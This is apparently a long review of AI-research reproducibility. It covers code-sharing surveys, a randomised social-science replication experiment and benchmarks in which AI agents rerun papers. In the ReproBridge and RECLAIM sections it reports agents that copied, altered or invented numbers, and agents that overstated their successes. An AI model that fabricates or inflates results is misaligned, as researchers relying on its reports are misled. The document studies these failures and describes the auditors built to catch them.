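In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and two colleagues, including Gundersen, use the 86% and the 33% to estimate how reproducible AI research has become. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, and answer yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it used public data. Among the papers that were empirical (about 92%), the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

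This is a version of Gundersen and Kjensmo's 2018 survey on a far larger scale, with one important improvement: Coakley and colleagues convert the documented features into a reproduction rate using results from actual attempts. For each year, they multiply the share of papers in each group by the rate that the 22 attempts gave for that group:

| Group | Assumed rate | Share in 2014 | Share in 2024 |
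|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and open data | 86% | 11% | 64% |
| Open data only | 33% | 57% | 27% |
| No open data | none given | 32% | 9% |
| Estimated reproducibility | | 28% | 64% |

For 2014 the calculation is 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28, and for 2024 it is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64. The share of papers with code and data in 2024 is also 0.64, but this is a coincidence.

Coakley and colleagues say they exclude papers without open data, but their arithmetic works only if those papers are counted as irreproducible. Excluding them means dividing by the share of papers with open data, which gives 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024 and reduces the improvement from 36 percentage points to 28.

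Uncertainty in the two rates makes a bigger difference. The estimate for 2024 is 35% with both rates at the lower ends of their confidence intervals and 78% with both at the upper ends. Even this range assumes that rates from 22 highly cited papers, several of them journal articles, apply to every paper at five conferences for eleven years. The calculation also doesn't account for reproducers having better software in 2024 than in 2018, or for many of the papers needing far more computing power.

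"Open code" also means different things in the two studies. In the 22 attempts, the reproducers had the code. Gemini only checked whether the paper mentions a link. In a manual check of 160 papers, it reported open code for 81, but nine of those had no open code. A genuine link may not lead to code either. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 35 links. Three repositories were inaccessible, one was empty, and two links didn't point to a repository. If the same share of links failed here, the estimate for 2024 would drop from 64% to about 58%.

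The share of papers found to have code varies widely with the counting method. Coakley and colleagues find open code in 69% of the empirical papers from 2024. *Paper2Code* (2025) found GitHub links in 19.5% of papers from three of the same conferences that year, but it searched only the abstracts and so missed links elsewhere in the papers. Code sharing may also have stopped growing. Hicsonmez and colleagues, whose count extends to 2025, find that public code at ICLR, one of these conferences, began to decline in 2023. Coakley and colleagues find no growth there between 2022 and 2024.

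They also tested whether the reproducibility checklists that conferences introduced from 2019 onwards had sped up the improvement. They compared the yearly trend before and after the checklist for seven features at five conferences. The trend was steeper afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. The main exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster at all five conferences, and most of all at NeurIPS.

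The most important assumption is that a paper's chance of being reproducible rises from 33% to 86% when its authors share code. This may be roughly true for someone who wants to rerun the experiments, but it has no support for independent reproducibility, because the 86% comes from running the authors' programs. The estimate would therefore rise as more authors posted code, even if no paper became easier to reimplement.

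Raff, who never used the released code, reproduced 67.6% of the papers that had it and 58.8% of those that didn't. The share of papers with open code was 13% in 2014 and 69% in 2024, so his rates give an estimated reproducibility of 60% for 2014 and 65% for 2024. By this estimate, the decade of code sharing improved the field's reproducibility by about five points instead of 36. But Raff's sample is biased too, and the difference between his two rates may be due to chance.

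Coakley and colleagues call their estimated reproduction rate highly uncertain. They acknowledge that they inferred it from documentation without testing any papers, and say they used the 22 attempts because they knew of no better data for a whole field. Their counts of what authors document are more reliable. The share of empirical papers with neither open code nor open data fell from 29% in 2014 to 4% in 2024.

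## A randomised comparison of teams with and without the code

Gundersen and colleagues' 86% and 33% are for different sets of papers, so the gap between them can't isolate the effect of sharing code. Giving every team the same paper removes the differences between papers. Randomly choosing which teams also get the code keeps differences between teams from biasing the comparison, because a skilled team is equally likely to land in either group. If teams could choose, the careful ones might all ask for the code, and their care would look like an effect of having it.

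Breznau and colleagues ran such an experiment in social science, starting in 2018. They chose a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who asked whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. Brady and Finnigan combined survey answers from 13 rich countries in 1996 and 2006 with each country's immigration figures. They reported odds ratios. For example, one ratio might give the factor by which the odds that someone wants the government to provide jobs change as immigration rises. A ratio of 1 means no association. The study was highly cited and had public data and code. Two of the three organisers had already obtained its numbers independently, so they knew the correct results.

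### What each group received

The organisers recruited volunteer teams of up to three researchers and promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever their results. They randomly assigned 50 of the 99 teams to a "transparent group", which received the article, its technical appendix and its code for the statistics program Stata. The other 49 teams, the "opaque group", received the same survey data but not the code. The organisers disguised the study from these teams and wrote them a methods section that gave the direction and significance of the results, but no numbers.

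Teams had three weeks, with extensions on request, and worked in their usual software. The organisers asked the Stata users in the transparent group to write their own code based on the authors' file instead of running it. All the transparent teams therefore wrote their own code but could consult the authors' code, which places their work between a plain rerun and a reimplementation. The experiment measures how much the authors' code and the rest of the package help people who write their own, which Raff did not measure.

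### Matching the sign and matching the number

Breznau and colleagues used two yes-or-no success criteria. A result matched in direction if it had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the 0.05 significance threshold. It matched exactly if its odds ratio was within 1% of the published one.

| Measure | Transparent group (39 teams) | Opaque group (46 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Results with the same sign and significance | 95.7% | 89.3% |
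| The same, after correcting teams' mistakes | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Results within 1% of the original | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| The same, after correcting teams' mistakes | 84.6% | about 56% |
| Average deviation from the original | within 1% | 32% |
| Teams with at least 95% of results matching in direction | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Teams with at least 95% of results matching exactly | 61.5% | 6.5% |

The 56% is inferred from the published rate for both groups combined. The 62.5% must be either wrong or based on fewer than 46 teams, because no whole number of teams out of 46 gives that figure.

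The transparent group matched the direction of a result about 6 percentage points more often than the other group, and the exact number about 29 points more often. All 14 teams that matched every number were in the transparent group. The 6-point difference is less certain. A team's 40 or so results count for much less than 40 independent attempts, because one error in preparing the data can spoil all of the team's regressions. When Breznau and colleagues compared whole teams, only the difference in exact matches was significant at the 1% level.

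The researchers had registered the size of the deviation from the original result as their outcome in advance and added the two yes-or-no criteria later. On the registered measure, the difference between whole teams with and without the code was not significant, probably because a few teams without the code were so far off that they made the average unstable. Some of those teams' results differed from the original by more than 500%.

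Uneven dropout could have biased the comparison despite random assignment. Eleven of the 50 transparent teams dropped out, but only three of the 49 opaque ones did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Even if all eleven missing transparent teams would have failed and all three missing opaque teams would have succeeded, the transparent teams would still have a higher exact-match rate, at 48% compared with 12%. The team-level gap in direction would disappear under the same assumptions, because only 31 of the 50 transparent teams (62%) would have succeeded.

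### Why teams got different numbers

Breznau and colleagues read every team's code and sorted the causes of deviations into six categories. About 70% of the teams took at least one step that made their results deviate from the original numbers.

| Source of deviation | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 29 cases in 24 teams | labelling the 1996 survey as 2006 and the other way round |
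| Procedural difference | 62 cases in 39 teams | counting people who help a family member at work as unemployed, where the authors counted them as part-time workers |
| Mistake or procedural difference, unclear which | 22 cases in 18 teams | turning the lowest education category into missing data |
| Missing component | 4 teams | preparing the data with mouse clicks and saving no record |
| Different interpretation | 3 teams | choosing 13 of 17 countries at random, when the description meant the 13 with survey data for both years |
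| Doubtful knowledge of the method | 3 teams | using Stata for the first time |

Procedural differences, the largest category, come from routine choices that researchers make without much thought. Brady and Finnigan's file specifies how to classify someone who helps a family member, but a careful reader of the article could reasonably classify that person differently. Breznau and colleagues found that exact replication required details that neither the article nor its supplement contained.

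Teams with the code did not always use it. One team noted that the authors hadn't said which country was the baseline and picked Australia, although the Stata file shows it was the United States. Stata users had a clear advantage over users of other software in the transparent group, but none in the opaque group. The published table lists this advantage as 24 points for direction, but its columns for the two criteria appear to be swapped, so the figure probably applies to exact matches. The teams chose their own software, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. Still, it makes sense that code helps less if the reproducer can't read it easily.

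The organisers also corrected 14 obvious mistakes by 12 teams, each with only one possible fix. The corrections raised both groups' rates by about three percentage points and left the gap between the groups in matching the direction of results almost unchanged, so careless errors don't explain that gap. The corrected rates are somewhat too high because the organisers skipped every team that already matched the direction of more than 95% of the results. Even so, about one in six of the transparent group's numbers was off by more than 1%.

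Breznau and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not a cure-all. They want journals to check code as well as require it, and they want better training in reproduction. They also calculate how many attempts a reliable verdict needs. If a single attempt gives the right answer 92.5% of the time, the rate for direction in both groups together, the chance that at least two out of three attempts do is

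0.925³ + 3 × 0.925² × 0.075 ≈ 0.98

This assumes that teams go wrong independently. Teams that all lack the same detail may make the same wrong guess, in which case further attempts add little.

### Separating the code from the published numbers

The opaque group lacked the published numbers as well as the code, so the experiment measures the combined effect of withholding both. A transparent team whose odds ratio came out at 1.4 instead of 1.1 could see that it had a problem to look for, but an opaque team could not. The opaque teams knew the direction and significance of the results, which is what the more lenient criterion tests. They may have done so much better on direction partly because they knew the answer. Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that their opaque condition was extreme. Someone reimplementing a machine-learning paper nearly always has its numbers.

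Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated the two using AI coding agents. They had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reproduce 72 coefficients from the same Brady and Finnigan study under five conditions, ranging from the research question alone to full access. Each agent made ten fresh attempts per condition. An exact match required the correct significance marker, and an odds ratio and a test statistic correct to three decimals, which is much stricter than the 1% rule.

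With only a description of the methods, Codex matched 1.1% of the coefficients. Adding the published table raised this to 39.4%, and adding the code raised it to practically 100%. Claude Code stayed below 1% on average until it had the code, and then also matched practically all of them. Given the methods and the table but not the code, both agents got the sign and significance right for more than 91% of the coefficients. These results support the view that the human teams' gap in exact matches came largely from the code.

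Alizadeh and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors to four data-preparation choices recorded only in the authors' Stata file. One was how to treat 999,996, which meant "no answer" to the income question. The agents also exposed an apparent misprint in the article, where a coefficient has two significance stars but its test statistic justifies only one.

Having the code helped the transparent group match the original numbers, but that doesn't mean the group gave Brady and Finnigan's conclusions stronger support. A team that copies a debatable classification from the original file will get the original number whether or not the classification is sensible. The opaque teams often classified people differently and still found the same sign and significance in 89.3% of cases, which suggests that most of the findings don't depend on those choices. By Drummond's reasoning about the speed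 of light, agreement between teams that made different choices is more informative, though it is weaker evidence here because the teams knew which direction to expect.

### What carries over to machine learning

The 39 transparent teams had the same paper, data and code, yet 24 matched nearly all the numbers and 15 didn't. The reproducer influences the outcome in machine learning too, so a verdict from a single reproducer, such as Raff, depends partly on who attempted the work. *ReproBridge* provides similar evidence for AI agents. Four language models attempted the same 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers using the released code, and their success rates ranged from 67.6% to 89.2%. Each model's rate varied by only one to three points across three repetitions, so luck doesn't explain the spread.

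Machine-learning papers also leave out details that a reproducer needs. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 23 papers from the 2024 ICML conference against 8,921 reproduction requirements that experts had compiled for a benchmark called PaperBench. They judged that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. About a quarter of the gaps were missing hyperparameters, which a reproducer without the code has to guess, much like the survey classifications in Brady and Finnigan's file.

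The size of the gaps doesn't carry over to machine learning, because Breznau and colleagues studied a single regression analysis on fixed data. Apart from rounding and small differences between programs, the same steps give the same odds ratios every time, so a 1% rule is reasonable. Training a neural network usually involves random numbers, and two faithful runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) can give different scores. *ReproBridge* collected five human-verified scores for each result, and for 328 of the 1,029 results these scores differed by more than 10% of the published value. A 1% rule would reject many correct reproductions of such results. A similar study of large models would also cost more, since 85 teams can each run a few dozen regressions cheaply, but 85 training runs of a large model are expensive.

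No machine-learning study appears to have randomly given or denied human teams the code for the same papers. *RECLAIM* compares papers with and without released code, but those papers also differ in other ways. The closest study is *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), which varies how much code AI agents receive for the same four papers. The researchers deleted between one and five functions from each paper's working code. The agents had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and come within 5% of the original code's results. The researchers removed the numerical results from the papers' text so that agents couldn't copy them.

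The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 36.5% of cases with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models almost never succeeded. If success on each function were independent, the rate with two missing would be about 13% (0.365²), so the drop is slightly steeper than that. These agents had at most 30 minutes per attempt and used models that developers have since replaced, so the rates are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The experiment also removed only part of the code. With one function missing, agents often succeeded without reading the paper at all, presumably because the surrounding code showed what the function had to do. And because success meant matching the original code's output, an agent that followed the paper faithfully would fail wherever the paper and the code differed.

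AI agents would make a full version of the experiment affordable, since the same model can attempt a paper many times from scratch, with the code provided in only half the attempts. But withholding code from a model works only if the model didn't see it during training. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild published biology software without its code, and checked the transcripts for details the agents hadn't been given. For ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design program from 2022, the researchers flagged signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. A fair trial would therefore need papers whose code appeared after the model's training data ended.

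## Rerunning released code from 36 ICML 2026 papers

The teams and agents in the last section worked with code that somebody had already checked. Most people who download a paper's code have no such assurance, and early studies of reruns didn't check the results. In *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues (2013) examined 613 papers on computer systems, 515 of which had results from a program that outsiders might be able to run. The team searched each paper and the web for the code, and emailed authors when they found none. They obtained code for 231 papers, 81 of them through email. Research assistants then spent up to 30 minutes trying to build each program. They built 123 programs and got 102 to run.

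Collberg and colleagues stopped there, without comparing any output with the published results. Even so, their verdicts depended on who tried to build the code. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, a public recheck, lists 34 programs that the study had marked as failures but others were able to build. It lists two confirmed failures and no programs that the study had wrongly marked as building, though nobody had rechecked another 63 reported failures. A revised report, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015), gives three figures for 402 papers backed by code. The team obtained and built the code within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers, and with any amount of effort for 48.3%. The share rises to 54.0% when it includes papers whose authors said that the code would build. The 32% that Gundersen and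 colleagues compare with their own 86% is the first of these figures, so it does not measure whether the code reproduced the results.

Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, randomly selected eight of the 723 papers that linked to code at EMNLP 2021, a conference on language processing, and got results from two. Of the other six, one program crashed after an hour, and another needed a file that was no longer online. A third trained its model but couldn't score it because the scoring package no longer worked. For two papers, the team couldn't tell which part of the code produced which result. For the last, the team received a fix too late to try it.

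Four of the six failures came with instructions, a list of required software, and scripts for training and evaluation, so they would have passed a checklist of released materials. The team also used a loose criterion for success, counting any rerun that produced results. In one of the two successes, a model that had scored 33.2 in the paper scored 5.8 in the rerun. Eight papers are too few to estimate a precise success rate (the 95% confidence interval for two out of eight is about 7% to 59%), but the list of causes of failure is useful.

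### What users complain about

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected such causes on a much larger scale by using the issues that users report on GitHub. They started with 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, and kept those with a GitHub link and at least one issue that a language model judged to be about reproducing the paper. This left 1,149 papers with 7,553 complaints, of four types:

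- The program crashes at the start, for example because a module is missing.
- It crashes later, during training or evaluation.
- It has the wrong setup without any crash: the released settings, data or trained model don't match what the paper describes.
- It runs to the end and gives numbers that disagree with the paper.

The third type, which Li and colleagues call "silent wrong setup", made up 52% to 59% of the complaints in every group of papers they examined. The category is broad and also includes missing trained models, but a study that only checks whether code builds and runs, as Collberg's did, would miss most of the problems in it.

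The complaints can't show what share of papers can be reproduced. The 1,149 papers are 9% of those accepted, but code that nobody uses gets no complaints, and Li and colleagues skipped repositories with more than 100 issues. They also had an AI agent inspect three repositories that had no complaints. It reported 18 problems. A manual check confirmed 14 of them and found that three others were real but exaggerated.

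Their main experiment tested whether agents could predict the complaints by reading the paper and the code without running anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed likely problems for each ICLR 2026 paper, and only the first ten counted. It named at least one of the actual complaints exactly for 59.7% of the papers. With only the code, it did so for 50.7%, so some problems become visible only when the code is compared with the paper. At about $1.26 per paper, this is a cheap first check. But GPT-5.5 matched only 25.4% of the individual complaints exactly, and it did worst on late crashes and wrong numbers, which usually show up only when somebody runs the program.

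### Five people per result

In *ReproBridge*, which appeared in November 2026, Yubo Wang and colleagues at Google and the University of Waterloo reran the released code of papers from ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They started with the 742 papers that the organisers had selected as "Spotlight" papers in 2026. A mechanical filter found 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical, and the team drew 50 of them at random. They dropped six because the code or other necessary files were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on closed commercial models, which left 36.

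The six papers without usable materials are arguably failures in a study of whether released code works. Dropping them limits the results to papers with usable materials.

The team took every score for each paper's own method from the main tables of the 36 papers, with a few exclusions, and got 1,463 results. They left out the scores of competing methods. If the invented paper from the first section were in the sample, they would check its 84% but not the 81% it reports for the usual training method, so they would not notice an unfairly weak competitor.

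Five people then reran each result on separate servers, starting from the same version of the released code. They could use AI agents for setup and debugging, but had to inspect the scripts themselves. They could repair the code as long as they still ran the experiment the paper describes, and they had to follow the paper where it disagreed with the code. They had to settle unspecified choices, such as random seeds, before seeing scores, and could not repeat a valid run to get closer to the published number. The last two rules are sensible because a reproducer who knows the published number could otherwise easily stop at the first run that matches it.

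| Outcome of the human reruns | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The published score agreed with the reruns | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| The code ran, but the scores disagreed | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, unavailable software or faulty code blocked the run | 186 | 12.7% |
| The run needed more computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The code ran for 1,212 results, and 85% of them agreed with the published score. Blocked runs were as common as disagreements, even though the team had already removed the papers with the most obvious gaps and the reproducers could make repairs.

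The 70.3% is a share of results, and some papers have many more results than others. Of the 1,029 results that agreed, two papers account for 82 each and another for three. Each of the 36 papers has at least three results that agreed, so the reproduction rate would be 100% by the standard of Gundersen and colleagues, who counted a paper as partly reproduced if any of its completed experiments matched. A rule like Raff's, which requires 75% of a paper's claims to be reproduced, would presumably give a lower rate, but the study doesn't report how the failures are spread across papers.

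For 398 of the 1,029 results, the reproducers only had to evaluate a model that the authors had already trained. This tests whether the released model gets its reported score, but not whether the training procedure in the paper produces such a model.

### How close is close enough

To decide whether a published score agreed with the reruns, Wang and colleagues used a simple model of what happens when somebody repeats an experiment:

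Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score a reproducer measures, and μ is the average score the experiment would give if repeated many times exactly as described. D is the shift caused by departing from the description, such as by using the wrong learning rate. ε is chance variation, which averages to zero. Averaging many runs removes ε but not D. The published score is also a single observation, so it may differ from μ by chance even if the original experiment was done correctly.

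In Marta's case, D is the roughly three points that the hidden averaging over ten crops adds. Five people who run the same code will all get the same D, which is also in the published 84%, so their scores will agree with it. Wang and colleagues assume that D is zero in the human reruns, and to make this plausible they had the five people check their setups against the paper and one another. But the rule that the paper takes precedence over the code helps only where the two contradict each other. The invented paper doesn't mention how many crops to use, so a careful reproducer could well have left the averaging in.

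The five scores then give a range for a sixth, called a prediction interval:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores, and t is about 2.78, from Student's t-distribution for a 95% interval based on five observations. The 1 under the root allows for chance variation in the new score, and the 1/5 allows for uncertainty in the mean of the five runs. If the half-width is below 1% of the mean, the team uses 1% instead. Otherwise, when all five scores are identical, as is common when people evaluate the same trained model, any rounding difference would count as a failure.

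Suppose five reruns score 79.0, 79.4, 79.1, 79.6 and 78.9. The mean is 79.2 and the standard deviation about 0.292, so the half-width is

2.78 × 0.292 × 1.095 ≈ 0.89

and the interval runs from about 78.3 to 80.1. A published 79.9 would agree with the reruns. A published 80.5 would not, although it is only 1.3 points above their mean and would easily pass the 10% rule that Raff used as a last resort. The team applies the interval in both directions, so a rerun that does clearly better than the paper also fails.

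This criterion is better than a fixed percentage because it adapts to how much each result naturally varies, but noisy results can pass it too easily. With five runs, the interval extends about three standard deviations on either side of the mean. If five reruns of the invented method averaged 81% with a standard deviation of one point, the interval would reach 84.04%, and the published 84% would count as reproduced even though the average rerun showed no improvement. For the 328 matched results whose reruns differed by more than 10% of the published value, a match is therefore weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

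Some sound results also fall outside a 95% interval by chance. If all 1,212 results that ran were faithful and met the formula's assumptions, up to about 60 would still do so. So perhaps a third of the 183 disagreements are due to chance, though it isn't possible to tell which ones from the data.

### A grade instead of a verdict

Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, object to any verdict of this kind. They point to four teams that reran the same study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large differences from the original, though only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. An earlier survey that Belz co-wrote found that just 14% of 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores in language processing were identical. Calling all the others "not reproduced" would group near misses with complete failures.

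They propose a grade, the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of all the scores for a result, including the original, as a percentage of their mean. With a correction for small samples it is

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × 100 × s* / mean

where n is the number of scores and s* is the standard deviation, adjusted because small samples tend to understate it. Zero means perfect agreement. For the model that scored 33.2 in its paper and 5.8 when Arvan and colleagues reran it, s* is 24.3 and the mean is 19.5, so CV* is about 140. The grade makes it obvious that this "success" was nothing of the kind.

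Belz and colleagues applied it to 18 combinations of a system and a scoring method, and got values from 1.6 to 18.2. For one text simplifier, several people scored the same output with different versions of a standard program, and their scores differed by up to 1.4 points. The scores varied even more when people also regenerated the output with the original code. A difference between a new score and a published one may therefore come from the scoring programs.

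Adding the published 80.5 to the five reruns above raises CV* from 0.41 to 0.82. Both values are excellent by the standards of those 18 cases, so the gap between the published score and the reruns is small. But 80.5 falls outside the prediction interval, so the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

Neither shows whether the paper's conclusion holds. Joost's 81% and the published 84% have a CV* of 3.6, better than 15 of the 18 cases, yet his reimplementation found no advantage for the new method. *QRA++*, a later extended version that *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) applies, also measures the share of findings that a rerun confirms, such as which of two systems is better. *ReproBridge* can't use such a measure because it didn't rerun the competing methods.

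### Handing over the repairs

The human reruns served mainly to prepare a test for AI agents. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a reproducer's success comes from the released materials, and how much from the reproducer's skill in filling the gaps. They gave four models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 1,029 results that had agreed with the human reruns. In one condition the agents received the paper and the code as released. In the other they received a package that Opus 5 had built beforehand from the same materials, without seeing the human scores. It had four parts:

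- repaired code, including any missing pieces;
- instructions and scripts for installing the right software and fetching the data;
- launch scripts that run a particular experiment and collect the right number;
- a guide that explains the settings, the repairs and the reasons for them.

Averaged over the models and three repetitions, the agents succeeded on 76.4% of the results with the released code and 92.6% with the package. The weakest model gained 23.2 points and the strongest 5.5, narrowing the gap between them from 21.6 points to 3.9. The package supplied much of what the weaker models couldn't work out. Building it cost about $140 in model fees per paper, which lower fees for later users would offset after about 8 to 13 rounds of reuse.

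These rates apply only to results that people had already matched. With the released code, the agents succeeded on about 54% of all 1,463 results.

The agents could see the published scores, so a matching number alone did not count as a success. A second AI system, the auditor, traced each reported value to the run that produced it and rejected values that the agent had copied, altered or computed incorrectly. In one evaluation, Gemini produced 869 matching numbers with the released code, and the auditor rejected 173 of them. In a speed test, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, which it had projected from part of the data. Two people checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid ones. The auditor had caught 31 of these and had wrongly rejected four valid outcomes. A few invalid matches probably remain in the totals, but a study that compared only final numbers would have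 counted all the invalid matches.

To find out which parts of the package mattered, the team removed them one at a time and had Sonnet 5 attempt 287 results from 12 papers:

| What Sonnet 5 received | Success |
|---|---|
| Released code | 73.9% |
| Released code plus the scripts and logs from an earlier attempt by Opus 5 | 81.2% |
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
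| Package without the software setup | 88.5% |
| Package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Package without the launch scripts | 89.9% |

Removing any one of the four parts reduced the gain, but none of the removals undid most of it. The agents could often rebuild what was missing. Without the setup scripts for one paper, Sonnet 5 spent a lot of effort assembling compatible software but still produced all 58 measurements. The ranking of the four parts is uncertain because it comes from a single round, and the biggest difference between any two removals is six results out of 287. The second row suggests that even an untidy record of an earlier attempt is worth publishing.

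The package also made some results worse. Across the four models in one evaluation, 136 successes became failures, while 813 failures became successes. Some of the new failures came from long experiments that ran out of time. But a package can also pass its builder's wrong decision on to everyone who uses it, the same risk word2vec's users took when they copied its code.

### Faults that don't stop the program

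One of the repaired programs tested a method for shrinking neural networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small labelled pictures. The released code took each picture's label from the folder it was in, but the 10,000 validation pictures, used to test the trained network, were all in one folder. The program ran without crashing but gave them all the same label. Gemini measured a validation loss (a measure of the network's error) of 8.898 with the released code and 2.288 with the package, which sorted the pictures into the right folders. The second figure is close to the paper's 2.303.

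The authors must have used correctly labelled pictures to produce their number, so the released program was evidently not quite the one they ran. Here the paper was right and the code was misleading, the reverse of the invented example. Someone who ignored the code and loaded the data in the usual way might never have encountered the problem.

In a separate analysis, agents compared the papers with their code without running anything, and recorded 238 contradictions between the code and explicit statements in the papers. That is 6.6 per paper, close to the rate *SCICOQA* found in its hand-checked sample. The most common subjects were hyperparameters (41), the quantity that training optimises (41) and the data (40). One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the code and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001. Another describes a distance, but its code uses the square of that distance,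 which changes how strongly training reacts to large errors. Nobody checked the 238 by hand, so some may be mistaken, and nobody measured their effect on the scores.

Contradictions between the paper and the code affect 669 of the 1,029 matched results, or 65%. The scores may have agreed anyway because most of these contradictions are harmless, or because the people who did the reruns corrected some of them first, since they had to follow the paper wherever it conflicted with the code. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. If they did make corrections, the 70.3% describes code that had been corrected to match the paper, and the rate for the code exactly as released would be lower.

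The agents recorded only 11 cases in which the code does something the paper does not mention. The true number is probably much higher, because the analysis started from what the paper requires and would rarely find a step that exists only in the code.

### Better packages, unchanged papers

Everyone who attempted these results, human or AI, had the authors' code, so none of the figures measures independent reproducibility. The package raised the success rate by 16 points, but the papers did not change, so reimplementing one of the 36 methods would be as hard as before.

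The guides give some idea of how hard that might be. They contain 932 entries, about 26 per paper, on points that the available materials left unclear and Opus 5 had to settle. A reimplementer would meet many of the same questions, as well as others that the code answers and the paper doesn't. One paper reports how far the formulas its method learned are from the correct ones, but doesn't explain how to combine the distances for several formulas. Working from the released code, Sonnet 5 added them up and got 60. The package specified the average, and a later attempt got the published 15. The guide now settles the question for anyone who reruns the experiment, but one more sentence in the paper would also have helped readers who work from the paper alone, as Raff did.

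## AI agents on 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, grouped by what the authors released

About one in eight papers at NeurIPS 2025 came without code. The estimate is from *RECLAIM*, a test of AI agents that a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published in September 2026. The team drew 1,000 of the conference's papers at random and had an agent search for whatever their authors had released. The search gave a verified answer for 687 papers, which the team sorted by how much of the work a reproducer would have to do:

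| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Share of the 687 papers | Papers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | code, data and trained model | run the experiment | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | code and data | train the model, then run the experiment | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | no code, though the data are public | write the method from the paper | 13% | 33 |

The other 10% either had no experiments or depended on materials that readers couldn't freely download. For the test, the team picked 100 papers, split equally across the tiers so that each tier's rate would be about equally precise, and checked by hand what their authors had released. Agents can rerun the authors' code in the Run and Retrain tiers, so only the Reimplement tier bears on independent reproducibility.

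### One result per paper

Before any agent started, the team chose one result for each paper, from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. SharpZO, for example, takes a model that links pictures with text and adapts it to a new task without computing gradients. Its target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten classes. The agent receives the paper, its supplement, links to the released materials and the target number, but has to work out from the paper which settings produced that number.

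A result of this kind counts as reproduced if it falls within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the target if the paper states none. For SharpZO, the target is 79.42%, so anything from 75.5% to 83.4% passes.

Each paper also has a compute allowance of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a powerful graphics processor. SharpZO reports 12.7 minutes on an older processor, which the team counts as 0.32 of an H100. Its estimate is therefore 0.07 H100-hours, or about four minutes, against an allowance of eight hours. Most of the estimates are less certain, because the team could take only 20 of the 100 directly from the papers.

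Most papers claim an improvement, which a single target doesn't test. SharpZO claims to beat earlier methods, but an agent can hit its target of 79.42% without running any of them. Targets of this kind make up 62 of the 100. Another 21 require the method to beat a baseline by any margin. Joost's 81% would pass against a target of 84%, as it would under Raff's 10% rule.

One paper studied LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models train. The target was a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 25.76 with the change, against 26.73 without it. The agent first had to fix the released code, which never turned the method on because it compared the setting "lns" with "LNS". It then measured 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The paper counts as reproduced because 24.93 is within 5% of the target, although the improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14 in a single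 pair of runs.

### Grading from the logs

The agents judged their own work poorly. They claimed 128 successes, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the four agents, claimed 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest, claimed 19 but had 27.

The team therefore had another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, grade each attempt from the files it left behind. Like the auditor in *ReproBridge*, the grader traces each claimed number to its source, and it checks that the agent used the right data, model and settings. It can recompute a score from saved outputs but doesn't repeat the experiment. Attempts get 0 to 10 points, and 8 or more counts as reproduced. An attempt gets zero if the agent made a number up, copied it from the paper, or measured something else and falsely reported it as the target. These violations disqualified 53 attempts.

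Three people also graded all 396 attempts that got started, one person per attempt, without seeing the model's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the grader has an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the grader's successes that the people also counted with the share of the people's successes that the grader found. If the people had also counted 73 successes, the two lists would have about 60 in common. That is good enough to compare totals, but some of the rates below rest on two to five successes, and one or two wrong verdicts would change them noticeably. Agents could also have tampered with the logs, because they could edit the folder that held them and the team added no check for this.

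### What the agents reproduced

Four agents attempted each paper once. Three of them use models with downloadable weights, and Muse Spark 1.2 is a hosted model from Meta.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
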